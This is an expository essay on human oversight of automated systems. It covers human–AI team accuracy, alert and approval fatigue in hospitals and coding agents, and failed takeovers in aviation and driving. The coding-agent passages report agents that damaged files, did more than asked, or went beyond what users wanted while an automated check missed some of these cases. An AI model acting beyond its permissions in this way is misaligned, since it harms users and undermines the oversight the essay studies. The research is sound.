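Accuracy on individual items can give an incomplete picture, and sleep medicine provides a modest example. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used AI to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. They usually identified individual awakenings no better than the AI alone, but when they used it with explanations as a quality check, they often did better on the overall counts, which matter more for diagnosis. The paper also argues for keeping people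 involved because they cope better with unusual recordings and because someone has to be accountable. The first is a good reason if reviewers can recognise unusual recordings, while the second is a separate reason that does not make them any better at finding errors.

### People with AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

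The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its verdicts. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

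Choosing the better of the two after seeing the results makes the comparison demanding, because chance slightly inflates the winner's result. Results also varied widely around the average. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which showed no overall effect in either direction.

A newer analysis suggests that the loss is not limited to older systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but they did worse, by 0.35, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30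 papers at each stage of the automated process, so errors in the data may remain. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new losses overlap, so the increase from 0.23 to 0.35 is not good evidence that the problem is getting worse.

People working with AI can do better than either alone. Courts can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but someone must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either the assistant or unaided reviewers. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

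Another possibility is that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions that told participants whether answers were right. The average effect of combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.17 without this feedback and +0.12 with it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied only the feedback.

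Feedback is a plausible remedy, but it has to include the cases that would expose a mistake. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues learned the outcome for every patient and still misjudged the drug, partly because they rarely withheld it from patients the AI had labelled as sensitive. A reviewer who learns only what happened after accepting the AI's advice would have the same difficulty.

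## Alerts and approval requests

Most of the reviewers described so far looked at every case. Designers use alerts and approval requests to spare people that work. An alert points out a case that may need attention, and an approval request stops a system until someone agrees to its next step. People pay less attention to alerts after many that were false or unimportant, which is called alert fatigue, and they scrutinize approval requests less after many routine ones, which is called approval fatigue.

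### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the problem it looks for is rare. The share of its alerts that are true is:

share true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ all alerts

where all alerts = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the problem. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that don't trigger one.

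Suppose 2% of hospital patients have a dangerous infection, and a detector has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 have the infection, and the detector flags 170 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 patients who don't have it. Only 170 of the 1,150 alerts (about 15%) are true, so staff get nearly six false alerts for each true one.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that are true | False alerts per true alert |
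|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 90% | 49% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 85% | 90% | 15% | 5.8 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 90% | 4% | 23 |
| 2% | 100% | 90% | 17% | 4.9 |
| 2% | 85% | 99% | 63% | 0.6 |

Catching every infection would barely change the share of alerts that are false, because false alerts come from the much larger group of patients without an infection. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the false alerts.

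Designers often accept many false alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach, common in safety-related work, of setting alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. This makes sense if a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but it assumes that people will keep responding to alarms in the same way after many false ones.

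The formula applies to alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the health records company Epic Systems to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model had 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one.

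The share of alerts that are true depends on the model's specificity as well as on prevalence. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet a smaller share of the older patients' alerts were true (13.7% against 22.9%). The model's specificity was 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger one.

These figures count each patient once, but staff would see a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By that measure, only 4% of alerts were true, or 24 false alerts for each true one. This test is harsh because it counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false, but it is closer to what a ward nurse would experience.

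The Boston hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had done so. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the model's first version. Staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The true alerts could be valuable, because they typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before staff first ordered a relevant test or antibiotic.

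Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. In the Boston data, muting made the model little better than chance at telling which patients were about to develop sepsis. An early alert would silence later ones, including those just before the patient became ill.

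### What an override shows

Doctors override most medication alerts, with estimates ranging from 49% to 96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two US medical centres where the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. But a high override rate does not prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. If only 15% of alerts were true, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 85% of them. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also distinguishes overrides from inattention, and lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions among the reasons for an override.

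In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied what makes clinicians tire of alerts. They analysed about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York clinics. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

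Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The rate did not depend on how many patients or visits a clinician had. This suggests that clinicians accepted fewer reminders because they had to sort useful ones from useless ones during a visit, not because their schedules were busy. However, clinicians who get more reminders also tend to have sicker patients, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference.

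Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that reminders lost their effect simply with time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and in an earlier trial, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

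Once clinicians in the New York study had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. They may have been dismissing the repeats unread, or they may have been right each time, since a drug combination that a patient tolerates is usually still safe three months later. The researchers did not assess which overrides were appropriate.

Doctors can keep accepting alerts at a similar rate for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on warnings that appeared when a doctor prescribed certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, with no significant change between 2020 and 2024. The alerts were uncommon and each concerned a known fact about the patient, but acceptance still ranged from 96% in emergency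 departments to 43% in rheumatology.

### Distrust and overload

People may ignore alerts because they no longer believe them or have no time to deal with them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students that separated the two causes. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. The alarm was equally sensitive for everyone, but the experimenters varied how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

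In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. When 70% or more of the alarms were true, they acted on nearly all of them. When only 10% were true, they acted on about 16% by the second half of the session. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It was sensible here, because a miss lost the students as many points as a false alarm, and they would have made the greatest number of correct decisions by ignoring every alarm.

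In the second experiment, students could check an alarm against other data, which took about eight seconds away from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and students checked most alarms even when nine out of ten were false. In the third experiment, nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. In the fourth, students had an extra task, and those for whom nine out of ten alarms were false went back to ignoring most of them.

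False alarms and workload therefore seem to do the most damage when they occur together. People who distrust an alarm will still look into it if they can do so quickly and have time to spare, but busy people save time by ignoring the alarms they trust least. A quick way to check an alarm addresses distrust, but it won't help someone who has no spare time. The students also had an unusually easy check, which gave the right answer within seconds, whereas checking a sepsis alert can mean examining the patient and waiting for blood results.

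*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 real alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to the true ones. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alert quickly and did not depend on it.

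### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command, changes a file or connects to the internet. Unlike the alerts above, these prompts usually appear for every action of a certain type, whether or not anything seems wrong. The share that should be refused could be far below 15%. The developer also has to judge them while working on something else, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that this combination leads people to approve prompts repeatedly just to keep the agent working.

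The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The approval rate means little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage when a request concerns something they have an opinion about. But developers may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show that people are good at spotting danger in plans.

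Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

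These numbers may not apply directly to working developers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own codebases, so they had less to lose and perhaps less sense of which commands were normal. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking anyone's decline. People who approve prompts without reading them may also get through more prompts, which would make the late group look worse even if nobody grew tired. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default.

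Approval fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because about 83% approved it even near the start, when they had seen few prompts. If every tester had done as well as that early group, the share who didn't approve it would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Some testers may, however, have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work.

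Part of the trouble may be that prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. Every report involved damage, so the study can't measure how often prompts prevent it.

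Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. This difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this inattention, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

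Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people who know more about the risks may simply be more honest about their habits.

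### Asking less often

If attention runs down with each request, a system that asks more often can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with a model of a tiring reviewer, though not with real people. The basic arithmetic is:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share sent to the person × share the person stops

Suppose the number of prompts did cause the difference between 17% and 5% in Anthropic's experiment. A developer who sees every action would then stop 5% of the dangerous ones late in a session. A filter that kept the developer at 17% by reducing prompts would stop about as many if it showed the developer only 30% of the dangerous actions. Either way, about 95% of the dangerous actions would go through. Cutting the number of prompts does little unless the remaining ones are also easier to judge.

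Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug interaction alerts. This fall does not by itself show that pharmacists paid more attention to the remaining alerts. If a hospital removed 50 of every 100 alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists always override, the rate would fall by the same amount without any change in attention. Removing those alerts is still worthwhile because it saves interruptions. To learn whether attention improved, the hospital would have to check how often pharmacists act on the alerts that matter.

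Some alerts are useless however carefully people read them, because they appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another version of the alert appears by accident when an outpatient doctor opens the record.

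In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted a coding agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% had stepped in because of a risky command. Prompts triggered by commands therefore miss much of what developers worry about. The survey could not test whether developers would catch more problems if the agent's questions were better timed.

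### Tiers, plans and actions that always need a person

Tiered systems reserve the most forceful interruptions for the most serious cases. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses three tiers for questionable prescriptions. A reminder only informs the doctor. A warning requires the doctor to change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it. A mandatory alert blocks the prescription until the doctor changes it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 flagged prescriptions and found that reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and mandatory alerts 97%.

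The mandatory figure is high because the software enforces those alerts, so it doesn't measure attention. The tiers also covered different kinds of problem, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients. Still, reminders made up 42% of all alerts and changed almost nothing, which is a strong reason to remove them or put the information somewhere that doesn't interrupt. A weakness of the warning tier was that, when a pharmacist was online to review a doctor's reason, the prescription went ahead if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds.

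AI companies are adopting similar schemes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should be sent to a person. Amazon's agent platform distinguishes requests for simple confirmation from requests that require a person to change the action or add information.

Designers can also sort actions by reversibility. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can review edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. An automated check examines riskier actions. This division is reasonable, but an edit is reversible in practice only if someone notices that it was wrong. Reading can also have lasting consequences if the file contains a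 password and the agent later sends that password elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would at least give people something relevant to judge.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take it more seriously. But a plan leaves many later choices to the agent, and practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. Plan approval would be safer if the agent had to check with the user again whenever it departed from the plan. Many developers in the survey wanted this, including 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested.

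Approving actions in batches reduces interruptions but can hide one bad action among many good ones. In the same survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Keeping batches small and limiting each to similar actions with similar effects seems sensible, but these studies did not compare batched approval with approving actions one at a time.

Automatic handling of routine cases has the strongest quantitative support, given the gap between 89% and 13.6%. The check is less reliable on harder cases. Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because it treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. A system that learns what to allow from a user's past approvals could make a similar mistake. Someone who has clicked "approve" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry, but the software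 would record those approvals as a preference.

Some actions should always need a person, such as deleting data permanently or changing a live production system. Anthropic advises developers to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but in an experiment people missed most dangerous commands. People might plausibly review more carefully when requests are rare and the stakes are obvious, but this is untested, and they also tend to miss faults they seldom see. A more dependable method is to require a deliberate act instead of a click. For example, the check in Claude Code's automatic mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave that mode or run the command personally. The list of such actions has to stay short, or people will get used to this step as well. In Shanghai, mandatory alerts were under 3%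 of the total.

Fewer prompts could also leave people knowing less about what the agent has done. In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive. But Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Those users seem to have switched from answering prompts to watching for trouble. Neither finding shows how well people understood what their agent was doing. People who have stopped following the agent will need a record to catch up from, but only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

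## Taking over when the automation fails

A developer can read a log to catch up on what an agent has done, but a driver or pilot may have only seconds to take over. People who take over after watching a system tend to respond more slowly and less well than people who were in control all along. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It arises partly because, as Bainbridge described, people's skills fade and they lose their feel for the process.

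### Six steps against the clock

To take over, a person has to notice that something is wrong, look in the right place, understand what is happening, decide what to do, act, and stabilise the system. The takeover succeeds only if:

notice + look + understand + decide + act + stabilise < time available

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when it alerts the driver to a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. Without braking, the car will reach the vehicle in five seconds. Stabilising here means stopping, which takes 64 metres under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. The driver must therefore start braking within 86 metres, which leaves 2.9 seconds for the other five steps.

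| Time until the driver brakes | Distance covered before braking | Total distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 124 m | Stops with 26 m to spare |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 154 m | Hits the vehicle at 8 m/s |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 184 m | Hits the vehicle at 22 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 214 m | Hits the vehicle at 30 m/s |

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. Drivers were quicker when the situation was more urgent, and when the takeover alert was a sound or vibration instead of a visual signal or no signal. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. They were also quicker if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, so the averages may underestimate how long drivers need for their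 first takeover on a real road.

An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the mean was longer. If, for example, takeover times had a mean of 3 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a long tail of slow responses (a lognormal distribution), about 45% of drivers would take more than 2.9 seconds and hit the stationary vehicle. One in a hundred would take more than 8 seconds.

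### A quick hand on the wheel

*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that the 129 studies measured how fast drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel by reflex and swerves, without understanding the situation or checking whether the next lane is free, would still count as having taken over quickly.

A sudden alarm makes this more likely, because a startled person may make abrupt, oversized movements and have trouble thinking clearly. Mode confusion, in which a person believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, can add to the problem. For example, a driver might switch off the automatic speed control by touching the brake but still expect the car to keep its distance from the one in front.

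The automation may also hand over at the worst moment, as Bainbridge warned, because it often disconnects when conditions exceed what it can handle. All of these problems appeared on Air France Flight 447.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 2:10:05, after ice crystals had apparently blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board. The final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructs those minutes from the flight recorders.

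The co-pilot who was flying took manual control immediately. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and as he corrected this he also pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds". But neither of them called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed.

After 46 seconds, a continuous stall warning began. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The co-pilot who was flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute but still near its cruising altitude, which made the problem harder to recognise.

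The crew needed to do very little at the start. With the autopilot off, the aircraft would still have held nearly level flight, so moderate inputs to keep the wings level were appropriate. One of the speed displays was correct again after 29 seconds. The BEA attributes the force of the first pull to startle and to a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. It could not establish why the co-pilot kept pulling. He may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said "I have the impression we have speed". AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the official causes, which include the airspeed failure and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

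The aircraft's displays made it hard for the crew to understand the problem. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about this to the crew. Instead, messages about the consequences appeared in quick succession. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

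There were also two opportunities for mode confusion. The computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a mode without that protection. The flying co-pilot may not have realized this, and if so, a stall warning would have made little sense to him. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, also disappeared and then came back in a different mode, guiding him to climb at 1,400 feet per minute instead of holding altitude. The BEA thinks he probably tried to follow the bars.

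The stall warning became misleading. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of the airflow as invalid, and the warning, which depended on that angle, stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

Air France had given both co-pilots simulator training for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but the exercise did not produce the many messages they later faced. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, and they knew each time that one was coming. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in charge, who had 2,936 flying hours to the other's 6,547. The airline did not train co-pilots to work as a pair without a captain.

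Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before. They too had tended not to use the procedure and to doubt the stall warning, but they had stayed close to their flight path. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had therefore assumed that the procedure was adequate protection. Air France replaced the probes on the first of its aircraft two days before the accident.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

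The crew of Flight 447 noticed the problem at once but never understood it. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the operator of an Uber test car noticed the problem only about a second before the crash. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

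| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
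| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash.

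The software gave the operator no help until it was too late. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

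If the system had alerted her at the start of that second, she would have had 1.2 seconds before the crash. Earlier in the trip, she took three seconds to take control after the system warned her of a disengagement. She might have been faster in an obvious emergency, but probably not fast enough to avoid the crash. The design relied on her already watching the road.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so real results might have been worse.

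About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

### Hands-free cars and stopped vehicles

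Partly automated cars on sale today create a similar problem for ordinary drivers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car stopped in the centre lane, killing the other car's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars, killing both of their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

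In both crashes, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars moments earlier, though in Philadelphia the driver of that vehicle then lost control. Avoiding the stopped cars was therefore possible but not easy. The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation system, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. It also blamed both crashes on overreliance on BlueCruise.

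These drivers received no request to take over. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because a sign or bridge can look like a stopped car to the sensors, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this rule. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to respond reliably when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

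The driver-monitoring camera gave little protection. It issued a first alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, in which a car at 75 mph travels about 167 metres. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. The camera also could not tell whether the driver was watching the road or a phone held in front of it.

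Ford pointed out, in a CNN report carried by KVIA, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB's criticisms concern the system's design, so they are compatible with that finding. The NTSB recommended that Ford make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances away from the road, and that BlueCruise work only when automatic emergency braking is on. It also asked regulators to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

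### Remote assistants and engineers on call

When a Waymo driverless taxi meets a confusing construction zone, it sends its sensor feeds to a remote specialist, according to Brown's trade article *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (2026). The specialist might tell the car to proceed cautiously in the rightmost lane, and the car then does its own steering and braking. Brown credits human oversight for Waymo's good safety record, but offers no evidence that separates its effect from that of the driving software.

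This arrangement avoids most of the timing problem as long as the car is safe while it waits. A remote assistant has to understand an unfamiliar scene before giving advice, so they could not prevent a collision that was a second away.

Waiting becomes a problem when one assistant serves many cars. Suppose each car needs help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes on average. An assistant with 48 cars gets 24 requests an hour, and the queueing formula used earlier for reviewers gives an average wait of eight minutes. If a power cut puts out traffic lights across the city and all 48 cars ask for help at once, the average wait rises to 47 minutes. The formula doesn't cover this case because the requests no longer arrive at random. A company therefore has to plan for the worst hour as well as the average one, and its cars need somewhere to wait without blocking traffic.

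Software engineers on call face the same six steps, usually with more time. For example, an alarm may wake an engineer at night because an online shop is charging customers the wrong amount. If AI agents wrote most of the code, the engineer may never have read the relevant part, and perhaps no colleague remembers why it works as it does. If agents also run the system, they may still be changing it while the engineer investigates. A record of the agents' actions would help, but few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept one.

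Software has an advantage over a moving vehicle, because engineers can often restore an earlier version before they understand the fault. If the shop mischarges 200 customers a minute, restoring yesterday's version in five minutes limits the wrong charges to 1,000, compared with 8,000 if the engineer first spends 40 minutes finding the cause. The engineer should also stop the agents from making further changes, which could undo the repair. Restoring an earlier version works only if the team has kept one that worked and it can still read any data the new version has changed.

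### Remedies for each step

Each remedy shortens some steps but not others. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies in place of pedestrians, which may have taught them to decide and act faster but could not help an operator who was looking at her phone. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts the driver after several seconds of looking away, which addresses the noticing step.

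Warnings also help people notice problems. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, takeover alerts were associated with takeover times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays, which put information in the driver's view of the road, with times about 15% shorter. But a system can only warn of problems it detects. An unnecessary beep does less harm than unnecessary hard braking, so it makes sense to warn on weaker evidence than braking would require. Uber's software neither warned nor braked during its one-second delay.

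Gradual transfer works when the system can predict that it will reach its limits. Uber's software alerted the operator before the car left the area it had mapped. If the operator did not respond, it sounded a second alert and slowed the car. For a sudden fault, it could only sound an alert as it disengaged. Gradual transfer also has to make clear who controls what. On Flight 447, the autopilot had disconnected but the flight director kept coming back on, and the BEA questions whether the flight director should have done so automatically.

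Displays of a system's limits can help people understand a problem faster. A message that the airspeeds disagreed would have pointed the Air France crew to the right procedure. The BEA also suggests a visual stall warning and a display of how close the aircraft is to its limits. A Ford driver would benefit from knowing that above 65 mph the cruise control does not respond to stopped cars, but only if the driver is watching the road.

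A practised emergency routine is most useful if it is safe to use before anyone knows the cause of the problem. When airspeed readings are unreliable, pilots set a known nose angle and thrust, which gives them time to investigate. Restoring an earlier version of software gives its operators time in the same way. Crews need to practise such routines without knowing when the failure will come, because the BEA found that familiar simulator scenarios had not prepared pilots for being startled. It also doubted that simulators could reproduce every way airspeed readings fail.

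Some systems can reach a safe state without human action. Automatic emergency braking does this for a car about to hit something, and a driverless car can pull over when its confidence in what to do is low. Where the car stops matters, because both BlueCruise crashes involved vehicles standing in a traffic lane at night. An aircraft in flight cannot pull over, so its designers have to rely more on automation that keeps working after a fault and on well-trained crews.

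### When not to count on takeover

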